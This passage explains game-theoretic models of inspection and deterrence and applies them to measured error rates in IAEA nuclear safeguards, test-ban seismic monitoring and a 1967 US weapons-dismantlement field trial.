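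*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version of Dresher's game, in which the inspected party can count the visits. Suppose there are two periods and the inspector has one visit. The party gains 1 from a violation if the inspector misses it and loses 1 overall if the inspector catches it. The inspector should use the visit in the first period with probability one third. If the inspector commits to this, the party complies in the first period and violates in the second only if the visit has already been used, which happens a third of the time. Doubling the loss from getting caught reduces the chance of a violation to a quarter.

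A commitment of this kind deters violations only while the inspector has inspections left. A Soviet government that wanted to test in secret would have had good reason to wait until the Americans had used up their three or seven visits for the year.

An inspector can also commit to a standard of proof. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) describe an inspector who announces in advance which observations will lead to an alarm. They report that various international safeguards systems use this principle and show that, under certain assumptions, the inspected party then complies.

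The inspector will want the strictest standard that still deters, because it produces the fewest false accusations. With the two bell curves two standard deviations apart, a gain from cheating of 0.45 and a penalty of 1.46, this standard accuses about one innocent party in 150 and catches 31 per cent of violators. If the announcement works, there are no violators, so the inspector knows that everyone it accuses is innocent.

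O'Neill objects to Maschler's approach because a government that had committed to a threshold would sometimes have to make an accusation it did not believe, even when it would gain more by staying silent and preserving the treaty. He sees no reason to expect a sensible government to do this unless forced, and he would assume commitment only if the modeller could name a political mechanism that forced it.

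His objection is stronger against promises to accuse than against promises to inspect. An agency with its own budget and a fixed schedule can keep inspecting parties it trusts. But governments usually have to decide whether to impose a penalty, and they will consider the particular case and may have other dealings with the accused.

### Better evidence and more doubt

O'Neill's own 1991 model leaves out commitment. A party learns how much it would gain from successful cheating, while the government knows only that this amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The party loses 1 if it is caught. The government receives 1 if it leaves an innocent party alone, −1 if it misses a violation, and 0 if it makes an accusation, right or wrong. It therefore wants to accuse whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure of guilt.

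The government sees a single indicator that reads "guilty" or "innocent". O'Neill compared two versions of this indicator. The bottom two rows of the table follow from his solution, with every accusation counted as a penalty.

| | Old indicator | New indicator |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" reading if the party violated | 30% | 76% |
| "Guilty" reading if the party complied | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the party cheats | 53% | 12% |
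| Chance of guilt after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of guilt after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |
| Chance of accusing a violator (p) | 32% | 47% |
| Chance of accusing an innocent party (q) | 22% | 6% |

The new indicator has lower rates of both kinds of error and reduces cheating by more than three quarters. Cheating becomes so rare that false alarms from the many compliant parties are as common as true alarms from the few cheats, so a "guilty" reading is as likely to be wrong as right. The government therefore accuses after only 62 per cent of "guilty" readings. With the old indicator, it accused after all "guilty" readings and about 3 per cent of "innocent" ones.

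The figure is exactly 50 per cent because each side responds to the other. If cheating were any rarer, the government would ignore every "guilty" reading, and parties would gain by cheating. If it were more common, the government would act on every such reading, and fewer parties would cheat.

O'Neill aimed this at officials in the Reagan administration. Eugene Rostow, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had promised in 1981 to keep ambiguity in verification to a minimum. A government that chose between the two indicators on that basis, looking only at how convincing a "guilty" reading was, would pick the old one and get more than four times as much cheating.

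In a second example, a better indicator raises cheating slightly, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. The new indicator gives "guilty" readings for 46 per cent of violators, up from 44, and for 10 per cent of compliant parties, down from 20. O'Neill's results imply that this government considers a missed violation ten times as bad as a false accusation, so it accuses a few parties even after an "innocent" reading. Such readings are more believable from the new indicator, so the government makes fewer of these accusations. The chance of accusing a compliant party falls from 23.8 to 10.3 per cent, and the chance of accusing a violator falls from 46.7 to 46.2 per cent. Parties anticipate this, and a few more of them cheat. Many governments would gladly accept slightly more cheating in exchange for fewer false accusations.

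As in the small game, the size of the penalty does not affect the cheating rate when the indicators are this simple. In the first example, if a party lost 2 instead of 1 when caught, the government with the new indicator would accuse after 40 per cent of "guilty" readings instead of 62 per cent, and 12 per cent of parties would still cheat.

This changes when evidence comes in degrees, which O'Neill thought more realistic. If the two bell curves, again two standard deviations apart, replace the indicator and the payoffs stay as in the first example, doubling the cost of getting caught reduces cheating from about 10.5 per cent to 5 per cent. The government also demands more evidence, so p falls from 47 to 32 per cent and q from 1.9 to 0.7 per cent. Because it acts only on stronger evidence, it remains willing to accuse even though it thinks cheating less likely. If it had kept its earlier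 standard of proof, the heavier penalty would have deterred everyone. So anticipation may cancel the effect of a heavier penalty, as in the small game, or only weaken it.

O'Neill proved a similar result for the difficulty of cheating. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion. Some argued that nobody would choose such rough seas for a test, but a state might choose them because it expected nobody to suspect it. O'Neill found that the first consideration outweighs the second, so when a test becomes harder to carry out, it becomes less likely, and a government should demand more evidence before it makes an accusation.

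None of these examples is relevant to the penalty ceiling, because with O'Neill's numbers an innocent party loses nothing when the government accuses it, and no party can refuse to join.

### Heavier penalties and stricter proof

Governments in O'Neill's model demand more proof after the penalty rises because they expect less cheating. They may also demand more proof because punishing an innocent party severely is worse than punishing it lightly. Andreoni (1991) made this argument in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* about courts that convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. As the penalty increases, the probability of conviction falls, so imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may encourage crime.

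Suppose that a violation is worth 0.65 and that governments tolerate fewer false accusations as the penalty rises. The bell curves are the same as before, and the rates of false accusation that governments tolerate are made up.

| Penalty | Tolerated q | Resulting p | Floor | Average loss to an honest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
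| 4 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 4.7 | 0.004 |

The penalty of 1 fails to deter because it is just below the 1.1 needed. The penalty of 2 deters. The penalty of 4 fails because governments now convict so rarely that deterrence would require a penalty of 4.7. An agreement can therefore have a maximum useful penalty even if honest members are in no danger of leaving. They are furthest from leaving under the heaviest penalty, where their average loss is smallest.

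A heavier penalty still deters more as long as it rises proportionally faster than p − q falls. Whether it does depends on how strongly the punishers react, and we cannot work out the strength of that reaction for governments from Andreoni's theory. Andreoni recommends making fines rise with the severity of the offence. Marginal deterrence supports the same policy for a different reason.

*Optimal Magnitude & Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment* (2018) points out that courts that dislike severe punishment may also avoid it by convicting the offender of a lesser crime. Governments could do the same by treating a serious breach as a technical one. The recorded detection rate would then look good, but violators would expect a much smaller penalty than the one in the treaty.

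In a simple model from The Big Questions' *How to Be Reasonable* (2016), a juror should instead convict on weaker evidence when the punishment is harsher. The juror weighs an average person's risk of being wrongly convicted against that person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and so considers how a general standard of proof affects crime. Choosing a standard this way is closer to inspector leadership than to deciding one defendant's case. A government deciding a single case, after the violation has or hasn't happened, has more reason to behave as Andreoni expects.

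### When the culprit may be someone else

In all of these games the inspector knows whom to suspect, but investigators of an explosion at sea or a cyberattack may not. Lando treated a country's risk of being blamed for another's act as fixed when raising the objection about mistaken identity, but that risk depends on how everyone else behaves.

Baliga and his co-authors model several potential attackers and one defender, who wants to retaliate only against the guilty. They distinguish three errors: raising a false alarm when nobody attacked, missing an attack, and blaming the wrong party for one. An attacker strikes if its gain, divided by the damage it would suffer from retaliation, exceeds the amount by which attacking increases its risk of retaliation. This is the penalty floor again, with that increase in risk replacing p − q.

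Suppose two countries are equally likely to have carried out a nuclear test at sea, and instrument readings can't show which one did. Each bears half the suspicion. If one becomes three times as likely to test, the other's share falls to a quarter. Governments then become less likely to punish the second country for any test, including one it did carry out, so it becomes more likely to test too. In the same way, one aggressive party in a larger group makes all the others harder to deter.

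American officials concluded that Russian military intelligence had exploited such suspicions when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In 1998 the United States traced intrusions into military computers to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. These cases illustrate the errors the model describes, but they do not test its predictions.

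Baliga and colleagues show that deterrence improves if the defender detects more attacks while identifying attackers equally well, if it has fewer false alarms, or if it misses attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. Deterrence can get worse if the defender detects more attacks that are hard to attribute, or if it pursues too much certainty.

The problem with certainty can arise even with a single suspect. Suppose a government thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that a party has cheated and accuses when it is more than half sure. A sensor gives an alarm for 80 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of innocent parties. An alarm raises the probability of guilt to 59 per cent, so the government accuses. It then acquires a laboratory test that confirms half of the true alarms and none of the false ones. If the test does not confirm an alarm, the probability of guilt is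 only 41 per cent, so the government does not accuse. The test has eliminated false accusations but cut p from 80 to 40 per cent. Since p − q has fallen from 70 to 40 percentage points, the floor is 75 per cent higher.

In this model too, a defender deters attacks better if it can commit to its response in advance. But it should not promise harsher retaliation in every case, and it may do best to promise less retaliation when the evidence about who attacked is especially ambiguous. Extra retaliation is most useful against the parties that are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because they have more to lose, and these may not be the most aggressive parties.

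Misidentification is a smaller problem for inspections on a country's own territory, since it is usually clear who is responsible for a factory or test site. It matters more for an agreement that covers acts nobody admits to, especially if outsiders could have committed them.

### Directions and magnitudes

O'Neill wrote that his model was meant to clarify the structure of verification decisions, not to generate numerical predictions. Its cheating rate of 12 per cent follows from payoffs he chose for convenience. Only the direction of an effect carries over, such as a better indicator making a "guilty" reading less conclusive, and only to games with the right structure. Spengler (2014) found that in a game with two offenders who may collude, heavier penalties on the client who pays a bribe can make corruption more likely.

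In the foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), the game theorist Akira Okada explains that if the inspector only wants to find a violation as soon as possible, the best schedule depends on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. Knowing whether inspections will deter the violation also requires political quantities, such as how much a false accusation would hurt each side. Experimenters can set these payoffs, as in the laboratory study *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015). For real governments, analysts have to guess the payoffs, but inspectorates can measure at least some of their error rates.

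## Measured error rates in nuclear safeguards and test-ban monitoring

Inspectors can calculate an error rate from the number of items they check and the precision of their instruments, or measure it by comparing their readings with cases where the truth is known. Most published rates for nuclear safeguards are calculated, because nobody knows how many diversions inspectors have missed. Seismologists could check their estimates of the size of US nuclear tests against the actual sizes, which the United States knew.

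### What the IAEA sets out to detect

The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). The IAEA also estimates how long it would take to turn each material into metal bomb components, assuming that the necessary plants are ready and tested.

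| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide, 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | Same as plutonium |
| Less enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
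| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The physicist Edwin Lyman, a critic of the plutonium industry, gives the corresponding detection goals in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for less enriched uranium. A state that started with plutonium metal could therefore finish the weapon components before the month was over.

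In the 1970s the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Both figures are design values. The false-accusation rate, q, should be much lower than the false-alarm rate if inspectors follow up alarms competently.

The IAEA no longer applies one set of values everywhere. Its 2022 glossary describes a separate approach for each state, with targets such as the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. These approaches are internal documents. Olli Heinonen, who once ran the safeguards department, found in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017) that the annual safeguards report had also begun to give less information about whether inspectors had met their goals. An outside analyst can calculate what a given inspection should detect, but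 has little way of finding out what p is for a particular country.

### Material that inspectors can count

The calculation is simplest for a store of sealed containers. Suppose the store holds N containers, and a diverter has to empty d of them, replacing the contents with something worthless, to collect enough plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors choose n containers at random and measure what is inside.

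Any one dummy escapes selection with probability 1 − n/N. If the dummies escaped independently of each other, all d would escape with probability

(1 − n/N)^d

Let β be the chance of a miss that the inspectors are willing to accept. Setting the expression equal to β and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Inspectors don't measure the same container twice, so the dummies' chances are not quite independent. The true chance of a miss is therefore slightly smaller than β, which makes the formula conservative.

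If material is stored in 200 containers of 1 kg each, a diverter who wants 8 kg has to falsify eight of them. Inspectors must measure about 50 containers for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy (90.5 per cent by exact calculation), but only 17 for a 50 per cent chance. If inspectors never accused an innocent party and every dummy they found led to a penalty, the penalty floor would be 1.1 times the gain from diversion with 50 samples and twice the gain with 17. Raising the penalty from 1.1 to 2 times the gain can thus replace two thirds of the measurements.

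Repeated visits also help if the dummies stay where they are. If each visit has a 50 per cent chance of finding a dummy, four visits have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one, though inspectors may not find it until the last visit. The glossary uses a 50 per cent detection probability as an example of how thoroughly inspectors might check fresh reactor fuel.

The sample has to be much larger when each container holds more. If each holds 4 kg, the diverter has to falsify only two, and a 90 per cent chance of detection takes 137 samples. If each holds 8 kg, the diverter has to falsify only one, and the same chance of detection takes 180 samples. A diverter could also take half the contents of 16 one-kilogram containers. Inspectors would then need only 27 samples, but their instruments would have to recognise a half-full container, and a quick test for empty ones would find nothing.

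False alarms are a minor problem here. If the instrument wrongly flags one good container in 1,000, a sample of 50 has a 5 per cent chance of producing a false alarm, and inspectors can measure the suspicious container again. The greater danger is that the operator has borrowed material from another facility for the inspection, which the IAEA lists as a method of concealment. Random sampling does not detect borrowed material, so inspectors may have to check both facilities at once. The formula works for anything that inspectors can identify and count, including AI chips, but it requires a complete list of the items and cannot find an undeclared nuclear programme.

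### Plutonium in pipes and tanks

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract its plutonium, so for much of the process inspectors have no separate items to count. The operator measures how much plutonium enters the plant, leaves it and remains inside, and the inspectors check the figures. The industry calls any shortfall "material unaccounted for". It could be stolen plutonium, plutonium stuck to the equipment, or a measurement error.

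Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the standard deviation of the measurement error is 1 per cent of that, or 80 kg. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors have to ignore any shortfall of less than 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. If someone diverts 8 kg, the expected shortfall rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the chance of an alarm rises from 5 per cent to 6.1 per cent.

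Even if every alarm led to a penalty, p − q would be only 0.011, so the penalty would have to be at least about 90 times the gain from diversion. It could be at most 20 times the membership surplus. A penalty can therefore work only if honest membership is worth at least about four and a half times as much as the diverted plutonium.

| Plutonium removed | Chance of an alarm | Penalty floor, as a multiple of the gain |
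|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 6% | 89 |
| 40 kg | 13% | 13 |
| 80 kg | 26% | 4.8 |
| 132 kg | 50% | 2.2 |
| 263 kg | 95% | 1.1 |

Larger diversions are easier to deter per unit of gain, but the gain itself probably grows with the number of bombs.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached the same conclusion in 1990 by calculating instead how much plutonium would have to disappear before inspectors could expect to notice. Lyman reports his answer for the Rokkasho plant in Japan as 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, assuming annual accounting and a measurement error of 1 per cent. The formula multiplies the standard deviation by 3.29 because the alarm threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, and a loss must exceed it by the same amount again to raise an alarm 95 per cent of the time. The table's figure of 263 kg comes from the same formula but assumes a higher throughput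 than the roughly 7.5 tonnes implied by Miller's figure.

The IAEA once used this quantity as a more realistic goal for large plants, because it accepted that it could not detect the loss of 8 kg. The revised criteria of 1991 omitted the goal. Lyman suspected that dropping it helped to hide how poor the accounting was.

Halving the measurement error would roughly halve the floor, to 41 times the gain. Lyman also proposed accepting more false alarms, as airports did after the attacks of September 2001. With a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, inspectors would detect the loss of 8 kg 23 per cent of the time, and the floor would fall to 34 times the gain. But the ceiling would fall from 20 to five times the membership surplus, so membership would have to be worth nearly seven times the gain for any penalty to work. Changing the alarm threshold alone cannot bring the floor below about 25 times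 the gain. Lyman's proposal makes sense only if someone can clear innocent operators quickly and cheaply after an alarm.

### Discrepancies that took years to resolve

Japan's experience suggests that it is hard to account precisely for the plutonium in a plant. At a plant in Tokaimura that made reactor fuel from plutonium, powder began to collect inside the sealed workstations soon after production started in 1988. By 1994 the plant had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator could measure the powder in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth even if nearly all of the missing material was in the equipment.

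The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the workstations open. The operator refused until an American pressure group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg.

Lyman gives several other examples. In January 2003 Japan admitted that its Tokai reprocessing plant had measured a cumulative 206 kg less plutonium than should have arrived in spent fuel. A few months later it attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. In 2002 European inspectors found an "unacceptable amount" missing from the accounts of a French plant at Cadarache, and they accepted the operator's explanation about two years later. In February 2005 the British site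 at Sellafield reported 29.6 kg unaccounted for, and its operator, BNFL, said the figure did not mean any material had left its plants.

These cases don't provide an error rate. If nobody stole anything, they were false alarms that led to no penalty, so q stayed near zero. But inspectors who treat discrepancies of this size as routine would probably respond to a real diversion in much the same way, which would make p very small too. Lyman criticised the IAEA for its reluctance to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations. Given the measurement errors, though, penalising such discrepancies would have punished operators for badly designed equipment.

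In one accident, the size of the loss was known. A pipe leading to a measuring tank at Sellafield's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked, and about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium collected on the site. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning. The plant's safeguards department noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and staff confirmed the leak a month later. Material accounting revealed a loss of 24 significant quantities, but far too late to meet the one-month detection goal.

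### What frequent accounting and surveillance add

The figure of 80 kg assumes that all of the year's measurements share the same error, as they would with a badly calibrated instrument. If the 12 monthly errors were independent, they would partly cancel. The yearly error would then be 23 kg, and the penalty floor would be about 21 times the gain.

Monthly accounting helps even if the error is shared. A month's throughput is 667 kg, so a standard deviation of 1 per cent is 6.7 kg. A diverter who takes 8 kg in a single month has a 33 per cent chance of causing an alarm, and the penalty floor drops from 90 to less than four times the gain. But a patient diverter can take two thirds of a kilogram each month, which again shifts the measured shortfall by only a tenth of a standard deviation and returns the chance of an alarm to 6 per cent. The IAEA calls these strategies abrupt and protracted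 diversion.

More frequent accounting produces more false alarms. If the errors are independent and inspectors apply the 5 per cent threshold every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent. A plant also normally has to stop and clear its equipment for a proper inventory. Near-real-time accounting avoids the shutdown by estimating what is in the tanks while the plant runs. Officials from BNFL and the European inspectorate said in 2001 that such a system was fully operational at Thorp, but after the leak BNFL said its accounting system was not designed to track material in close to real time.

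Surveillance does not require measuring a large flow precisely. Cameras and seals monitor the routes by which someone could remove plutonium, so their performance need not get worse as throughput grows. Suppose, for illustration, that they catch half of all removals and wrongly implicate 1 per cent of innocent operators. The penalty floor is then about twice the gain, and the ceiling is 100 times the membership surplus.

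Adding the annual accounts as a second, independent ground for punishment would make this system worse. The chance of catching the removal of 8 kg would rise from 50 to 53 per cent, but the chance of a false accusation would rise from 1 to 6 per cent. The floor on the penalty would rise slightly, and the ceiling would fall to 17 times the surplus. The accounts are more useful for prompting a second look at the camera footage, or for checking for losses that cameras cannot detect, such as plutonium that leaves in liquid waste. Surveillance can also fail if an operator tampers with the equipment or sends material out by an unmonitored route.

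### Measuring a 150-kiloton limit

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both sides could easily detect explosions of that size, so the disputes were about how large the explosions were.

Seismologists estimate an explosion's size, or yield, from the strength of the waves it sends through the earth. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives the general relationship as

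magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

Seismologists estimate A and B from the magnitudes of explosions with known yields. The bias correction accounts for differences between test sites in how well the rock transmits seismic waves.

For American tests in Nevada, estimates from P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the earth, were correct to within a factor of 1.45 in 95 per cent of cases. The factor was 1.74 for a second type of wave and 2.13 for a measure called seismic moment. Combining all three reduced it to 1.33, as one would expect if their errors were independent.

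The US government claimed to measure the yield of Soviet tests only to within a factor of two. In 1987 the Defense Department told the Senate that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons could "with 95 percent probability" have been as large as 300 kilotons or as small as 75. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this wording misleading, because it made 300 kilotons sound likely. Only 5 percent of cases fall outside the range, half on each side, so a 300-kiloton test has a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 kilotons or less. If the errors are independent, the chance that two such tests would both appear to comply with the 150-kiloton limit is one in 1,600, and for three tests it is one in 64,000.

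The Senate heard less about the opposite error. Suppose that an honest party tests at exactly 150 kilotons and a violator tests at 300. The accuser condemns any test whose estimated yield exceeds a chosen threshold. With normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale and no bias, the rates for a single test are:

| Accuse above | q, factor of 2 | p, factor of 2 | q, factor of 1.3 | p, factor of 1.3 |
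|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 50% | 97.5% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 190 kt | 25% | 90% | 4% | over 99.9% |
| 225 kt | 13% | 79% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 300 kt | 2.5% | 50% | under 0.1% | 50% |

Treating every yield estimate above the treaty limit as a violation would condemn half of all compliant tests conducted at the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this to speeding, noting that police do not ticket a driver whom radar records at 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone. It suggested that a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. That standard is reasonable if estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but if they are accurate only to within a factor of two, it would still condemn one in four compliant tests at the limit.

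An honest party can protect itself by staying well below the limit. If it tests at 100 kilotons, its chance of a reading above 225 kilotons drops from 13 to 1 per cent, even with the less accurate method. But it then gives up tests that the treaty allows, which reduces its membership surplus.

The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of tests. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons would have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more. If a single high reading counted as a violation, almost any country that regularly tested at the limit would be found in violation. The average of the 20 readings is much more reliable, since random errors would move it by more than 17 per cent only one time in 20.

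A cheat must know an error's direction in advance to exploit it, so random error is of little use. A country that exploded 300 kilotons in the hope of a low reading could just as easily get one of 450, and each further test would increase the chance of an obvious violation.

### A bias that averaging could not remove

The American estimates of Soviet yields were biased upward because they relied on a formula derived from tests in Nevada. The rock deep under the Nevada test site is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them strongly. The same explosion would therefore register as larger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

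The difference was about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. On the simplified assumption that a tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude by one unit, an uncorrected bias of 0.35 makes a 150-kiloton test look like a 336-kiloton one. With this bias and a factor-of-two random error, 87 per cent of compliant tests at the 150-kiloton limit would produce readings above 225 kilotons, compared with 13 per cent without the bias.

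Averaging makes this problem worse, because more data narrows the range around the wrong number. The mean of 100 such readings would probably lie between about 313 and 360 kilotons, so an analyst who considered only the random error would be almost certain that the Soviets were cheating. Combining several types of measurement would not remove a bias they share.

The US government applied a correction, but for years it was too small. Panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger one, and the government increased it several times. A partial correction can still do harm, because if analysts subtract 0.20 when the true bias is 0.35, a 150-kiloton test looks like one of 212 kilotons.

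In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central yield estimates above the limit, depending on the method. Applying the same method to American tests put about the same number above the limit. The American result shows how many apparent violations the method would find in a country that Washington believed was complying.

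The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues examined the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986. With a bias correction of 0.35, P waves gave yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. Including surface waves where they were available lowered the average to 150. The agreement between the two kinds of wave is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had chosen the correction to make them consistent. Reducing the correction by a tenth of a magnitude unit, to 0.25, would raise the P-wave average to about 192 kilotons on the same simplified scale, so the verdict on Soviet compliance depended heavily on the choice of correction.

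The largest explosions at the Kazakh site grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed, and some analysts concluded that Moscow had stopped observing the limit. Others replied that the Soviets might have moved their larger tests there from the Arctic. Studies of the whole distribution of yields, including work at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, found that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. Moscow also offered to let American scientists measure explosions at its site, which would have made past violations easier to prove.

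Calibrating a test site removes most of the bias in seismic yield estimates. Scientists set off an explosion whose yield they know or can measure independently, and use it to correct the seismic formula for that site. The American method of independent measurement, CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole near the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and scientists use the speed at which it shortens to calculate the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment expected seismic estimates to be equally accurate once the Soviet site was calibrated, without foreign teams at every test.

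The treaty already provided for an exchange of data on calibration explosions, but only after ratification. The Senate had withheld its consent partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. Not ratifying the treaty helped keep those measurements uncertain, although many experts doubted that data supplied by Moscow would be worth much without independent checks. In December 1987 the two governments announced that Americans could use CORRTEX on one or two explosions at the Soviet site.

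In 1974 American officials considered accuracy to within a factor of two good enough, but by the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3. Many observers suspected that they had chosen this figure because CORRTEX could achieve it.

### How small a test can monitors identify?

A ban on all tests requires monitors to identify very small explosions. They have to detect a signal and then show that it came from a bomb rather than an earthquake or mining. The second task always requires a stronger signal. In 1985 instruments in Norway clearly recorded a 0.25-kiloton Soviet explosion from 3,800 kilometres away. But the Office of Technology Assessment thought stations outside the Soviet Union could identify explosions only down to about one kiloton, and only if nobody tried to hide them.

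The most effective way to hide an explosion is decoupling, which means setting it off in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. This can make the signal up to 70 times smaller at low frequencies and perhaps seven to ten times smaller at high frequencies. In 1988 the experts were confident they could monitor tests above 10 kilotons even if a country was determined to cheat. Their estimates of the lowest yield that a good network inside the Soviet Union could reliably monitor ranged from one to 10 kilotons.

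The CTBTO has certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities in its worldwide network. In October 2025 its head, Floyd, said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". In February 2026, replying to the American charge against China, he gave the more modest limit of 500 tonnes. Neither of his two statements that month includes a detection probability or a false-alarm rate for this threshold, so it can't be converted into p and q.

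JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese foreign-policy institute, finds the change between Floyd's two statements unexplained. The difference between detecting an event and identifying it may explain the change. The first statement ruled out only events "consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test, which left room for the two weak, unidentified signals in the second. But the first statement also spoke loosely of "detecting" explosions above 500 tonnes, where the second spoke of "identifying" them. This wording helped China's ambassador in Vienna, who cited the first statement on 11 February to rebut the American charge, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), although the network had not shown that no test took place.

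The American evidence for a test is not conclusive either. The Arms Control Association reports that Yeaw put the event's magnitude at about 2.75. The two locations Floyd published are almost 60 kilometres apart, so the signals came either from two different places or from a source the network could not locate precisely. The American claim that China muffled, or "decoupled", the explosion is physically plausible. DiNanno also made this claim in remarks quoted in *Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim*. If the signal is proportional to the yield, full decoupling could make a 500-tonne explosion look like one of about seven tonnes at low frequencies, or 50 to 70 tonnes at high ones. But a small earthquake or an ordinary mining blast would also produce a weak signal.

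A violator who conducts a test this small therefore has little reason to fear being found in violation on the network's readings alone. Lowering the threshold for accusation to catch such tests would risk more false accusations, because many more small earthquakes and industrial explosions could be mistaken for tests. Other intelligence might tell them apart, but outsiders cannot measure its error rate.

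## What field trials and laboratory experiments found

The organisers of a field trial know which cases are violations, so they can measure how often inspectors miss violations and how often they raise false alarms. The United States ran such a trial with real nuclear weapons in 1967. Since then, social scientists have run laboratory experiments in which paid volunteers can steal from, inspect and punish one another. These experiments show how people respond to penalties and to mistakes.

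### Forty real weapons and 32 fakes

In 1965 the United States offered to transfer 60,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium-235 to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000 kg. Each side would destroy nuclear weapons to supply the uranium while the other watched. American officials used a trial, Field Test 34 (FT-34), to find out whether inspectors could tell if the weapons were real and how many design secrets they would learn. The trial was the culmination of a programme that the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had set up in 1963 to test disarmament measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*.

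The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes how 26 inspectors, all but one serving officers, followed weapons through four nuclear plants. Each of the four identical batches contained ten real weapons and eight fakes. Teams of two or four inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they had plausible evidence that it was fake.

At the lowest level of access, inspectors could only weigh a weapon and measure its outside, with its markings and doors taped over. At the next level, they could look through open doors and use Geiger counters. Higher levels allowed them to use instruments that identified the radioactive material inside and, finally, X-ray plates.

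| Highest access allowed | Fakes called fake | Real weapons called fake | All calls correct | Classified items revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only | 3% | 15% | 48% | 34 |
| Open doors and Geiger counters | 40% | 10% | 68% | 41 |
| Neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 53% | 8% | 75% | 60 |
| X-ray plates | 62% | 5% | 80% | 112 |

According to the report's synopsis, the share of correct calls ranged from 49 to 81 per cent. Inspectors who saw only the outside did worse than the 56 per cent they would have scored by calling every weapon real.

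Suppose every call of "fake" led to a penalty. With outside inspection alone, inspectors accused an honest host more often than a cheating one, so no penalty could deter cheating. With Geiger counters and open doors, the penalty floor would be 3.3 times the gain from cheating, and the ceiling would be ten times the membership surplus. With X-rays, the floor would fall to 1.75 times the gain and the ceiling rise to 20 times the surplus. Greater access reduced both false accusations and missed cheating, which a stricter standard of proof would not do.

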